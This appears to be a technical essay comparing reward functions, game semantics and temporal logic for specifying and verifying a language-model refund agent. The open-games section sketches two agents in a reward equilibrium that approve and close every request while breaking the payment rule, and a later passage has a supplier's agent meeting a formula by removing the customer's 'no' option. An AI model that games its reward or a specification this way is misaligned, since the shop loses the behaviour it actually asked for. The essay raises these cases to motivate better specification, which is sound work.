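In this setting, some deterministic policy is still optimal from every starting state if future rewards are discounted. A constrained problem may have no such policy, and may require the agent to randomize its actions. But under strict priority, the refund agent would never pay a refund if apparent approvals had even a one-in-a-million chance of being invalid, because never paying is slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only goals that nobody is willing to trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

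### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel and Ho suggest treating a reward function as syntax whose meaning is the ordering it puts on policies. Two reward functions then have the same meaning if they order all policies the same way, much as two different programs can be contextually equivalent. We can also ask which orderings reward functions can express.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of the trajectories that policies produce. For each kind, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. In their main example, an agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

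The shop's rule that English and Spanish speakers must get the same offer has the same structure. Suppose the agent may offer 20 or 30 in each language. Let e(n) and s(n) be the rewards for offering n in English and in Spanish, weighted by how often each language comes up. The two fair policies have values e(20) + s(20) and e(30) + s(30), and the two unfair ones have values e(20) + s(30) and e(30) + s(20). The fair values have the same sum as the unfair values, so the fair policies can't both score higher than both unfair ones.

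Adding memory to the state sometimes solves this problem. If the agent serves an English speaker and then a Spanish speaker in one run, the designer can store the first offer in the state and reward the agent for matching it. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group resolved the two-state example by enlarging the state. But if each run contains only one customer, no run contains both offers, so even a reward that depends on the whole history leads to the same two equal totals. A strategy specification can still express the rule because it applies to the agent's whole strategy rather than to single runs.

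Bowling and colleagues determine exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. A Markov reward represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility: independence, continuity, completeness (any two options are comparable) and transitivity (preferences don't run in circles). The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. When the preferences have a utility function u, it amounts to

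u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1,

where t·A means that step t happens first and A follows. Putting the same step in front of two futures may weaken the preference between them but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

The refund rule breaks the fifth axiom if the reward depends only on the latest exchange. After the agent has named 20, responding to a yes with pay(20) is better than responding with pay(200). After it has named 200, the preference reverses. The designer can fix this by adding the last named sum to the state.

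A reward machine does the same job systematically. It is a finite-state device that runs alongside the agent and tracks the history that the reward depends on. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this turns a history-dependent reward into a Markov one, so standard learning algorithms work again. The refund agent would need one machine state for each possible sum, so the number of possible sums would have to be limited.

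Some results about what reward can express depend on how an agent would reply in situations that never arise. If no customer ever says no, an agent that would pay after a no has the same value as one that wouldn't. Abel and colleagues count a case of this kind as a failure of reward, whereas Bowling and colleagues assume that policies leading to the same histories are equally good. The difference between the two agents matters to a shop that trains its agent on unusually agreeable customers. If a strategy specification includes the play in which the customer declines, an agent that would pay after a no violates it even if no customer has declined yet.

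Skalse and Abate add two more kinds of task, one of which involves risk aversion. A risk-averse designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the second averages more. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of at least 0.5, no Markov reward produces the transformed total on every trajectory. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward can't depend on that amount.

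Skalse and Abate call the other kind modal, because it concerns what could happen as well as what does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A shop might similarly require that it can always reverse a payment. In any one environment, the designer can list the states that allow a reversal and build a reward from the list. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment, so the shop would need a new list for each new payment service. A strategy specification is only partly better. It can require the agent to respond properly when a customer cancels, but the game has to assume that the payment service can reverse a payment, because that depends on the environment.

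These theorems are less of a problem for reward if the task is simply to follow one policy. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some Markov reward, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for the rest. Reward can also easily express a plain prohibition. If each forbidden payment earns −1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policies are exactly those that never make a forbidden payment. It is harder when the same number must also express how much the shop wants refunds paid. Skalse and Abate also argue that in practice the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the optimal one.

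Other formalisms have limits too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines, long-run average reward and temporal logic. It checks all 289 ordered pairs and finds many pairs in which each formalism can express something the other can't. For instance, a designer who wants a certain result with probability at least 0.5, and has no preference among higher probabilities, can't express this with any function that scores single trajectories. The most expressive of the 17 formalisms are probably impractical to optimise in general.

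Several rewards together can express much of what a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that captures it. A policy is acceptable here if every component reaches its lower bound. If English and Spanish requests are equally common, the equal-treatment rule needs two components. One is the offer in English minus the offer in Spanish, the other is the reverse, and neither may average below zero. This works for deterministic agents, but an agent that picks its offers at random could have equal averages and still treat individual customers differently. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) moves further from reward by defining tasks with goals and constraints. Each goal is a function that gives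 the probability that an action in a given state achieves the goal.

### Open games

Optimal behaviours for separate goals are harder to combine than strategies are. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one on one occasion, and the big cheese and a small pink one on another. If it averages the best routes for the two goals, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route.

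Hedges (2019), in *The game semantics of game theory*, offers a bridge between composition and payoffs called an open game. It is a piece of a game in the economist's sense, with a boundary where it can join other pieces. In each piece, the environment supplies a starting value x, the system chooses an output y, the environment returns a result r, and the system passes back a final value s. A fixed way of playing is called a lens, and consists of two functions:

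- v_λ turns x into y;
- u_λ turns x and r into s.

Suppose a second lens μ takes y as its input, produces an output z, receives a result q, and passes r back to the first. The composition rule for the two is

- v(x) = v_μ(v_λ(x))
- u(x, q) = u_λ(x, u_μ(v_λ(x), q))

For example, suppose λ calculates a refund by subtracting 5 for postage from the price of an order, and μ converts the refund to cents. An order of 25 gives a refund of 20, which becomes a payment of 2,000 cents. The bank then reports a charge of 50 cents. μ converts this to 0.50 and passes it back to λ, which adds it to the refund and reports a total cost of 20.50. An outside observer sees 25, 2,000, 50 and 20.50, but not the 20 and 0.50 that λ and μ exchanged. Hedges derives the rule as game semantics does, by letting the two strategies interact and hiding the moves between them.

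An open game adds choices and payoffs. It has a set of strategies, each of which determines a lens, and a relation that specifies which strategies win in which contexts. A context is a pair (h, k), where h is the starting value and k gives the payoff for each possible output. A single decision-maker with strategy σ wins if

k(σ(h)) ≥ k(y) for every possible output y.

When several players control the system, the system wins if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

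Winning in this sense can't be determined from a single play, because it depends on what the agent would have earned by choosing differently. Suppose the typical refund, in which the agent asks for approval, gets it and pays 20, is worth 10. If the fine for skipping approval is 20, asking was optimal, because skipping would have earned −10. If the fine is 1, asking was a mistake, because skipping would have earned 9. The log is the same in both cases. A breach of the shop's payment rule, by contrast, is visible in the play where it happens.

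When two open games are joined in sequence, a pair of strategies wins if each one wins in a context that includes the other. The equilibria of the whole therefore follow from the parts. But the shop can't certify a refund agent as optimal once and install it anywhere, because a different approval agent changes the context and may change the best response. Hedges notes that real examples rarely have a strategy that wins in every context, so he mostly considers particular contexts. A component with no choices to make, such as the payment layer, is a game with no players, and it always wins because nobody in it could do better.

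An equilibrium can still be bad for the shop. Suppose the refund agent earns a reward for every request it closes, and the approval agent earns one for every request it approves. If they approve and close everything without mentioning a sum, neither can earn more by changing its behaviour, so they are in equilibrium even though they break the payment rule. An open game can therefore explain why two agents behave as they do, but the shop still has to specify which behaviour it accepts.

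### What reward does better

Many of the shop's goals are matters of degree, such as quick replies, few unnecessary questions and satisfied customers, and it will accept a little less of one for more of another. With a reward, the shop can express these trade-offs and compare two agents that both obey every rule. It can also distinguish an agent that fails once in a million requests from one that fails every day, whereas both violate a strategy specification.

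Reward also gives a training algorithm a signal to learn from after each action, whereas a verdict of "unacceptable" on a whole strategy doesn't identify which reply to change. Abel and colleagues distinguish deciding what the task is from choosing a signal that conveys it to a learner, and they suggest that reward belongs to the second step. On that view, the shop could write a strategy specification first and then look for a reward that trains an agent to meet it.

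They also show how to do this in small cases. Given a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, their algorithm sets up linear inequalities that require every acceptable policy to score higher than any unacceptable policy that differs from it in one action. It either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. In a test, the agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, where its steps sometimes slipped sideways. With the computed reward, it learned exactly one of two very cautious acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from both.

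The method requires a complete model of the environment, and the shop has no such model of its customers. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. They also ran experiments with randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set differed more from each other.

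### Probabilistic strategies

Game semantics can borrow one of reward's advantages, the use of probability. Vincent Danos and Russell Harmer developed a game model for programs that toss coins in the early 2000s. In such a model, a strategy σ gives each play a number between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding it. The empty play gets 1. If a is the environment's next move after a play s, then

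σ(sab₁) + σ(sab₂) + ... ≤ σ(s),

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the agent's possible replies. Any shortfall is the chance that the agent never replies. A deterministic strategy is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1.

Suppose a language-model agent always asks for approval and names 20, but after the customer says yes, it pays 20 with probability 0.999 and 200 with probability 0.001. The agent's strategy then assigns 0.999 to the play `refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes, pay(20)`. This is the probability that the agent makes its moves if the customer makes theirs, so the designer doesn't need to estimate how often customers say yes. The shop could require that, whatever the customer does, the chance of a wrong payment during a request is at most 1 in 1,000. The limit has to cover the whole request because a customer who keeps asking questions may give the agent more chances to make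 a mistake.

Probabilities also preserve some information that hiding would otherwise remove. The unreliable approval agent from earlier sometimes approves and sometimes asks questions forever. If it approves with probability 0.9, the outer play `refund, pay(20)` has probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the customer waits forever.

Probabilistic strategies can express more of what a reward expresses, but not all of it. Koenig and Shao's strategy specifications have no probabilities, so a designer would need a new definition of refinement to replace one agent with another under a 1-in-1,000 limit. Probabilistic strategies also contain no payoffs, so they give the chance of a wrong payment of 200 but not how many delayed refunds the shop would accept to avoid it.

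## How does this compare with temporal logic?

Most of the shop's requirements concern the order of events. For example, the agent must not pay before the customer approves, and it must eventually close each request. Computer scientists usually write such requirements as formulas of temporal logic. Pnueli proposed this in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) for programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final result to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that temporal logic also dominates the literature on specifying agents built on language models.

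### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, called a trace. For the refund agent, each step is one move, and a conversation that has ended continues with idle steps forever. The formulas combine simple statements such as "yes" (the customer approves at this step) with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
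|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then |

Pnueli's example of a correct operating system is one that eventually grants every request. The corresponding formula for the shop is G(refund → F done). According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Pnueli's original logic had only the operator "forever" and could not describe programs completely, so later researchers added operators such as "next", "until" and "since".

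### Safety and liveness

The obvious formula for the payment rule, ¬pay U yes ("no payment until the customer approves"), is too strong because U also requires the customer to approve eventually. The agent can guarantee that no payment comes before a yes, but it can't guarantee a yes. The typical refund satisfies the formula, but if the customer says no and the agent correctly closes the request, the formula is false.

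Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, separate these two kinds of demand. They define a property P as a set of infinite sequences.

- P is a **safety** property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a **liveness** property if every finite beginning has some continuation that brings it into P.

"No payment before a yes" is a safety property, since nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can undo the violation. "A yes eventually comes" is a liveness property, since a customer who has said nothing for a year could still approve tomorrow.

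Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the set of sequences whose finite prefixes can all be extended to a sequence in P, and let L contain every sequence that is in P or outside S. Then S is a safety property, and S ∩ L = P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix can be extended to a sequence in L. If a prefix can be extended to a sequence in P, that sequence is also in L. If it can't, every sequence that extends it is outside S and therefore in L.

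Rules about what the agent may do are safety properties, and rules about what it must do are often liveness properties. But a duty with a deadline, such as "close every request within 20 moves", is a safety property because any violation is certain by a known move.

### The refund rule as a formula

To drop the demand for a yes, the shop can use the weak form of "until". The formula p W q means (p U q) ∨ G p, so q may never happen as long as p then holds forever. For a single refund, the rule is

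¬pay W yes

This places no restriction on anything after the first yes, so the agent could pay three times on one approval. For repeated refunds, the shop adds a second formula, which requires a new yes after each payment:

G(pay → X(¬pay W yes))

Amounts are easier to handle with operators that look backwards. Let Y p mean that p held at the previous step, and let p S q ("p since q") mean that q held now or earlier and p has held at every step after that. Write say(n) when the agent names the sum n, and "say" when it names any sum. The full rule is then

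G ∀n ( pay(n) → Y( ¬pay S ( yes ∧ (¬say S say(n)) ) ) )

The agent may pay n only if there has been a yes with no payment since, and n is the last sum the agent named before that yes. The typical refund satisfies this condition. Paying 200 after naming 20 violates it, and so does paying 20 twice after a single yes.

If refunds are whole numbers up to 500, "∀n" abbreviates 500 copies of the formula, and the rule stays within ordinary temporal logic. If there is no upper limit, the rule needs first-order quantification, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a formula is satisfiable, since none can do so even for first-order logic without time. Checking the rule against a finite log is still easy, because only the amounts that appear in the log matter.

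### Requests inside requests

Suppose a customer returns a bundle. The refund for the bundle opens a separate refund for each part, and a part may itself be a bundle. The customer approves each refund when it opens, and the agent pays each one just before it closes. With one bundle inside another, the approvals and payments come in the order yes, yes, pay, pay. The formula for repeated refunds rejects this order because there is no yes between the two payments. But each payment has its own approval, which is what the shop wants.

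No finite automaton can check this rule if requests can nest to any depth, even if all the sums are the same. Suppose an automaton has k states. Among the k + 1 counts of approvals from 0 to k, two different counts, i < j, must leave it in the same state. From that state, it either accepts j payments in both cases or rejects them in both. But j payments are correct after j approvals and wrong after i, so the automaton is wrong in one case. Every LTL formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so no LTL formula expresses the rule either. A shop that limits nesting to three levels can express the rule in LTL, though the formula will be clumsy.

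The rule needs no counting if it uses justification pointers. The pointer version of the payment rule already links each payment to a yes for the same request, so the shop only has to add that no two payments may point to the same request. The pointers contain the information that the automaton could not store, so the log needs a new identifier for every request.

Temporal logics of calls and returns are another solution. They describe nested words, which are sequences with a link from each call to its matching return. *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words* (2008) describes one such logic, CaRet, which extends LTL with operators that follow these links. According to *POTL* (2019), CaRet has an "abstract" version of "until" that stays within one function call and skips any calls nested inside it. If "refund" is a call and "done" is its return, a CaRet formula can require that each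 request, excluding any requests nested inside it, has at most one payment and none before a yes.

LTL can express exactly the first-order properties of ordinary sequences. Researchers conjecture that CaRet can't express all the first-order properties of nested words, and they have designed other logics that express exactly those properties. The links in a nested word can't cross, which is a more serious limit for the shop. If Ann opens a request, Ben opens another, and Ann's closes first, the links would have to cross. Justification pointers can cross, so they also work for conversations that overlap without nesting.

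### From traces to strategies

Suppose a supplier delivers an agent whose approval screen has only a "yes" button. All its conversations satisfy the payment formula, because every payment follows a yes. The formula specifies which traces are acceptable but not which side controls each move, so an agent can satisfy it by removing the customer's options. In the refund game, "no" is one of the customer's moves, and the shop can require a reply to it.

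Temporal logic can make the same distinction through realizability. The designer first divides the moves into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the agent controls. A formula is realizable if some strategy for the outputs makes it true whatever the inputs are. Suppose the shop requires the agent to ask for approval at once and eventually close the request:

G(refund → (X confirm ∧ F done))

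The typical refund satisfies this formula, but no agent can guarantee it, because the customer may never answer.

The usual remedy is to add an assumption about the environment. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) does this for a robot that shares a building with another robot. If the other robot leaves a certain region when asked, under stated conditions, the first robot must fulfil every request to enter a region. The shop's specification could similarly assume that customers always answer "confirm", written G(confirm → F(yes ∨ no)), and that the payment service always replies.

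This assumption creates a loophole. In the refund game, a customer who has asked "amount?" can't answer "confirm" until the agent names a sum. An agent that ignores the question therefore prevents the customer from answering, which makes the assumption false and frees the agent from its duty. The shop can fix this by assuming less. The customer has to answer "confirm" only if the agent answers every "amount?":

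G(amount? → F say) → G(confirm → F(yes ∨ no))

Reactive synthesis is the problem of finding a strategy that realizes a formula. The problem goes back to 1957, when Alonzo Church asked for a method of building a circuit from a logical description of how its outputs should depend on its inputs. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game between the circuit and its environment. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 10 could need 2^(2^10) steps, a number with 309 digits.

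Schweppe and Schmuck's method turns a formula into a game by converting the formula into an automaton and combining it with a map of the possible situations. Each situation in the game has a number called its colour, and the agent wins if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. For a refund agent that handles one request at a time, the colour could be 0 when no request is open, 1 while one is open, and 2 when one closes. The agent wins if requests keep closing, because the highest recurring colour is 2, and loses if a request stays open forever, because the only recurring colour is 1. An unapproved payment could also make the agent lose by leading to a situation with colour 1 that the play never leaves.

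They compute a strategy template from this game. The template describes many winning strategies at once by listing actions that the agent must never take, actions that it may take only finitely often, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing if it keeps getting the opportunity. For example, a template could allow a refund agent to ask a reluctant customer to reconsider, but only finitely often. Like a strategy specification, the template leaves the agent some freedom but still requires it to cope with whatever the environment does.

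Plummer and Cîrstea (2025), in *Traces via Strategies in Two-Player Games*, connect traces and strategies more directly. They define the meaning of a position as a set of collections of traces, where each collection contains the outcomes that one strategy allows. Suppose the refund agent asks confirm(20), with the sum included, and the payment service always replies. Two of the collections are:

- { `refund, confirm(20), yes, pay(20), ok, done`; `refund, confirm(20), no, done` }
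- { `refund, confirm(20), yes, done`; `refund, confirm(20), no, done` }

The agent chooses the collection, and the customer's answer determines the trace. Strategy specifications alternate the two sides' choices in the same way. Plummer and Cîrstea prove that a collection belongs to the meaning of a position exactly when some strategy forces it. They also prove that the same theory covers random environments if distributions replace the collections. The theory covers only strategies that always end the play, so it excludes cases where the customer can ask "amount?" forever.

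Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, can be used to state what a group of participants can enforce. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F ok means that the agent has a strategy that guarantees a successful payment whatever everyone else does. Once a customer has asked for a refund, this is false, because the payment service may not reply. But ⟨⟨agent, service⟩⟩ F ok is true, because the two together can move the money without the customer's approval. This weakness isn't visible in the refund game, which treats the customer and the payment service as one Opponent. These formulas describe only what the participants could do, so the shop still has to check what its agent does.

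### Ong's theorem

Game semantics can also help check whether a program satisfies a temporal formula. *On model-checking trees generated by higher-order recursion schemes* (Ong, 2006) uses it to prove that an algorithm can check a very large class of properties for programs that pass functions to each other. This class includes the properties expressible in all the standard temporal logics.

A recursion scheme is a set of rewriting rules that generates a tree, usually an infinite one. As Ong explains in *Verification of Higher-Order Computation*, recursion schemes are in essence programs in a small functional language with recursion. An example in *Model Checking Higher-Order Programs*, with its symbols renamed for the shop, is:

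- S → F done
- F x → br x (yes (F (pay x)))

The symbol "br" marks a branch where the customer either opens no further requests or approves another one. The variable x holds the remaining work, which grows by one payment with each approval. If we leave out "br", the paths through the tree are "done"; "yes, pay, done"; "yes, yes, pay, pay, done"; and so on. This scheme has order 1 because F takes a tree as its argument. A scheme of order 2 can also pass functions on trees as arguments, and so on for higher orders.

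Ong's theorem shows that monadic second-order properties of such trees are decidable at every order. Monadic second-order logic can quantify over points in the tree and over sets of points. The modal mu-calculus can express the same properties of trees, and checking its formulas is n-EXPTIME-complete for schemes of order n, so the worst-case time for any algorithm grows as a tower of n exponentials. *Complexity of Model Checking Recursion Schemes for Fragments of the Modal Mu-Calculus* (Kobayashi and Ong, 2011) shows that the tower is one exponential shorter for properties of single paths, which include those of LTL.

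The proof relies on hiding and on views:

1. The tree that the program generates may be very irregular, so Ong replaces it with a computation tree built from the program's text. This tree has only finitely many different subtrees.
2. Each path in the original tree corresponds to a play of the program's strategy. Restoring the play's hidden moves gives a "traversal" of the computation tree, which jumps around whenever the program uses an argument it received earlier.
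3. An automaton that reads a tree from the top down can't follow these jumps. But Player's view of a traversal is always an ordinary path, so the automaton can follow that path, guess the results of the jumps, and check that its guesses are consistent.
4. Because the computation tree is so regular, an algorithm can decide whether the automaton accepts it.

Game semantics is no longer the only way to prove this result. *Higher-Order Recursion Schemes and Collapsible Pushdown Automata* (2020) credits Ong with the first proof and proves the theorem using an equivalent kind of machine. Naoki Kobayashi developed a type-based approach, which led to one of the most competitive tools for checking recursion schemes, according to *Domains for Higher-Order Games* (2017).

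The theorem covers programs that nest calls to any depth, but the logic can't be used to count. For the tree above, an algorithm can confirm that no payment comes before the first approval, but no formula of the logic can express that each path has as many payments as approvals. Kobayashi's work on resources suggests a solution. He reduced questions such as "does the program close every file it opens, and never use it afterwards?" to checking recursion schemes, even for programs that keep opening new files. If the shop's software treats each approval as a resource and a payment as its one permitted use, the rule applies to each approval separately and requires no counting.

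This would work for the conventional code around a language model, with the model's possible replies treated as branches. It would not work for the model itself, because a recursion scheme for it would be unmanageably large.

### Learning from a temporal formula

A designer might instead train an agent to maximize the probability that a formula is true. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a limit on this approach using the PAC (probably approximately correct) standard, which requires a learner to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials it can calculate in advance. An LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is true.

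Their counterexample also works for refunds. Suppose the agent can send a refund through either of two banks, and its objective is that the money eventually arrives. Each attempt has a small probability p of taking effect, in which case the good bank delivers the money and the bad bank loses it permanently. Otherwise, nothing happens and the agent can try again. The agent doesn't know which bank is which, and in N attempts its chance of seeing a delivery or a loss is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts give it a chance of only about 0.1%. If it sees neither, it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, the money never arrives. More attempts don't solve the problem, because p could be smaller still.

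A deadline removes the difficulty. If the money must arrive within ten attempts and p is tiny, both banks will almost certainly miss the deadline, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference.

The same limit applies to safety formulas such as "the money is never lost". It matters less for the shop's payment rule. The theorem covers environments with no restrictions, but the agent controls its own payments, so it can obey the rule without learning anything about the banks.

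Later work recovers weaker guarantees. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that PAC learning is possible if the learner knows roughly how long a run takes to settle into its long-term behaviour. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reached a similar impossibility result at the same time as Yang and colleagues, but left open whether a learner could approach the best policy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that it can, by translating formulas into long-run average rewards that depend on a finite memory.

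*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) proves a stronger result without using rewards. Its algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and tightens its accuracy at each stage. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it produces is optimal. The proof covers objectives of reaching a target, and LTL objectives in general reduce to these. But that stage depends on probabilities the learner doesn't know, so the shop would never be sure it had trained for long enough.

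Strategy specifications would have these limits too, because they can require something to happen eventually without setting a deadline. An agent would then have the same difficulty with the two banks.

### Readability, tools and composition

Temporal logic is easier to read. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* argues that formulas are easier to understand and explain than rewards, and they are probably easier than strategy specifications too. A manager could learn to read G(refund → F done) in a few minutes, whereas reading ⊓ₐ ⊔ₖ requires remembering whose choice each symbol represents. The formula with amounts shows that this advantage shrinks as the rules get more complicated. Correct formal specifications are hard to write in any notation. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English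 into PDDL, a formal planning language, had the right meaning.

The two differ more in their tools. Engineers can check systems against temporal formulas with established programs such as SPIN and NuSMV, and some monitors for language-model agents use similar formulas. Game semantics has produced algorithms and machine-checked proofs, but no tool nearly as widely used.

Neither notation can express everything the other can. An LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time, so it can't require the agent to make the same offer to English and Spanish speakers, though extensions that compare several traces can. A strategy specification can express that rule, but it can't forbid a wrong payment while still accepting an agent that stays silent. The LTL formula G(¬wrong payment) does both. The shop could use the game to define the moves, their owners and their pointers, and then write its prohibitions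 as temporal formulas about the plays.

Temporal logic also supports some reasoning about composition. If the refund agent always satisfies φ and the approval agent always satisfies ψ, their joint log satisfies both, provided that neither formula depends on the very next step. A formula that uses the operator X may fail in the joint log, because another component's move may come between the two steps.

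Promises that depend on each other are riskier. Suppose the refund agent promises to name a sum if the approval agent eventually approves, and the approval agent promises to approve if the refund agent eventually names a sum. Both promises hold if neither agent ever does anything. The winning strategies described earlier avoid this circularity because each component relies only on the component that supplies it.

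Game semantics has a clearer advantage when the shop hides internal moves. Suppose the refund agent alternates between two helpers from one request to the next, starting with the first, and only the first can grant a bonus. A temporal formula can state this while the helpers' moves are visible. Once they are hidden, the rule becomes that only odd-numbered requests can bring a bonus. LTL can't express that rule because it can't distinguish odd from even positions in sequences of arbitrary length. In game semantics, composing strategies and hiding their internal moves always produces another strategy.

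## Can an agent be checked against such a specification?

For some programs, a computer can work out the whole strategy from the program's text and compare it with a specification, so one check covers every possible environment. Researchers call this algorithmic game semantics. The method works on some of the software a shop would put around a language model, but not on the model itself.

### Strategies that fit into a finite automaton

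In 2000 Dan Ghica and Guy McCusker studied a fragment of Idealized Algol, the language that adds memory to PCF, with only finite data, loops instead of recursion, and types of order at most two. They showed that each program's complete plays form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. Since two programs are equivalent exactly when they have the same complete plays, an algorithm can decide equivalence by comparing their automata.

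The payment layer described earlier, which checks each payment order against the customer's approval, fits into this fragment. If every refund is for the same fixed sum, the layer is one line of code:

`new x := 0 in f(x := 1, if x = 1 then (x := 0; pay) else skip)`

The private variable x is 1 while there is an unused approval. The unknown function f stands for everything that uses the layer, including the customer and the language model. The layer gives f two commands. One records an approval. The other handles a payment order. If there is an unused approval, this second command erases it and then calls the payment service. Otherwise it does nothing. The function f can run the two commands in any order and any number of times.

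The layer's strategy takes three steps to compute. In the expressions below, a bar separates alternatives, a star means "any number of times", and a plus means "at least once".

1. Write down the plays with the moves of x still visible:
   start · open · ( approve · write(1) · ok · noted | order · read · ( 1 · write(0) · ok · pay · paid · finished | 0 · finished ) )* · close · end
2. Keep only the sequences in which x behaves like a memory cell, so that each read returns the latest value written, or 0 if there is none. An automaton with two main states, one for each value, can check this.
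3. Delete the moves of x, because nothing outside the layer can see them.

Each step turns a regular language into another regular language. The result is

start · open · ( order · finished | (approve · noted)⁺ · order · pay · paid · finished )* · (approve · noted)* · close · end

The automaton for the middle part needs to remember only one fact:

| Unused approval? | Environment's move | What the layer does | Unused approval afterwards? |
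|---|---|---|---|
| No | approve | Notes it | Yes |
| No | order | Finishes without paying | No |
| Yes | approve | Notes it | Yes |
| Yes | order | Pays, then finishes | No |

To check that each payment has its own approval, the computer builds a second automaton that raises an alarm at any payment made without a new approval since the previous payment. It then runs the two automata side by side through every combination of states they can reach. In each combination, the two states match on whether there is an unused approval, so the alarm never goes off. The check covers conversations of any length, even one in which the customer approves a million times, which no finite set of test conversations could do. It should also include unfinished plays, because the money has gone even if the conversation never ends.

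Suppose a programmer forgets to erase the approval. Comparing the faulty version with the correct one reveals a conversation where they differ. After `approve, noted, order, pay, paid, finished, order`, the correct layer finishes and the faulty one pays again. A third version that stores 0 for "approved" and 1 for "not approved" has the same plays as the correct one, so the computer would accept it as a replacement.

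### Where decidability ends

Ghica and McCusker's result depends on the order of the types. Luke Ong and Andrzej Murawski found out in the early 2000s what happens at higher orders, still with finite data and no recursion:

| Order of the program | What recognises its complete plays | Can an algorithm decide equivalence? |
|---|---|---|
| Two | A finite automaton | Yes |
| Three | An automaton with a stack | Yes |
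| Four or more | In general, nothing simpler than a full computer | No |

Unrestricted recursion makes equivalence undecidable even at order two. The agent that handles a single refund has order two, and so does the layer, because f takes plain commands as its arguments. If refunds can be any whole amount up to 500, the layer has to distinguish 501 possibilities instead of two, which is still easy for a computer.

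Researchers have built several tools on these results, including Mage for second-order programs, Homer for third-order ones, and Hector and Coneqct for parts of ML and Java. *Some Models and Tools for Open Systems* (Faella and Legay, 2005) describes a tool that turns a program's game into a finite graph and passes it to an ordinary model checker, which can then test statements that begin "for all environments". These tools are research prototypes for small languages, and nobody seems to have used one on software for AI agents.

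The calculation above also assumes that f does one thing at a time. If f can run two payment orders in parallel, both may read x = 1 before either erases it, and the layer pays twice on one approval. Khan found this failure in existing agent frameworks. Dixon and colleagues study a language whose environments can run things in parallel like this, and where equivalence quickly becomes undecidable. Even the simpler question of whether a program can ever reach a bad state is undecidable for the language as a whole. They found a fragment where this question is decidable by limiting how far from its declaration a program may use a variable or a lock. Their algorithm reduces the question to reachability in Petri nets, which is decidable but can take an enormous amount of time in the worst case.

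### Why the method stops at a language model

A language model also has a strategy, because it gives one reply to each transcript once its random draws are fixed. If its context is limited, it can read only finitely many transcripts. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 full-length transcripts, far too many to list the reply to each.

The layer's strategy was easy to compute because each piece of its text has a known effect on the plays. A semicolon puts one sequence after another, and declaring a private variable removes that variable's moves. A language model's code also consists of simple operations, but these multiplications and additions are much the same in every model of a given design. Whether the agent waits for approval depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to divide them into parts whose meanings would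 combine into a strategy of manageable size.

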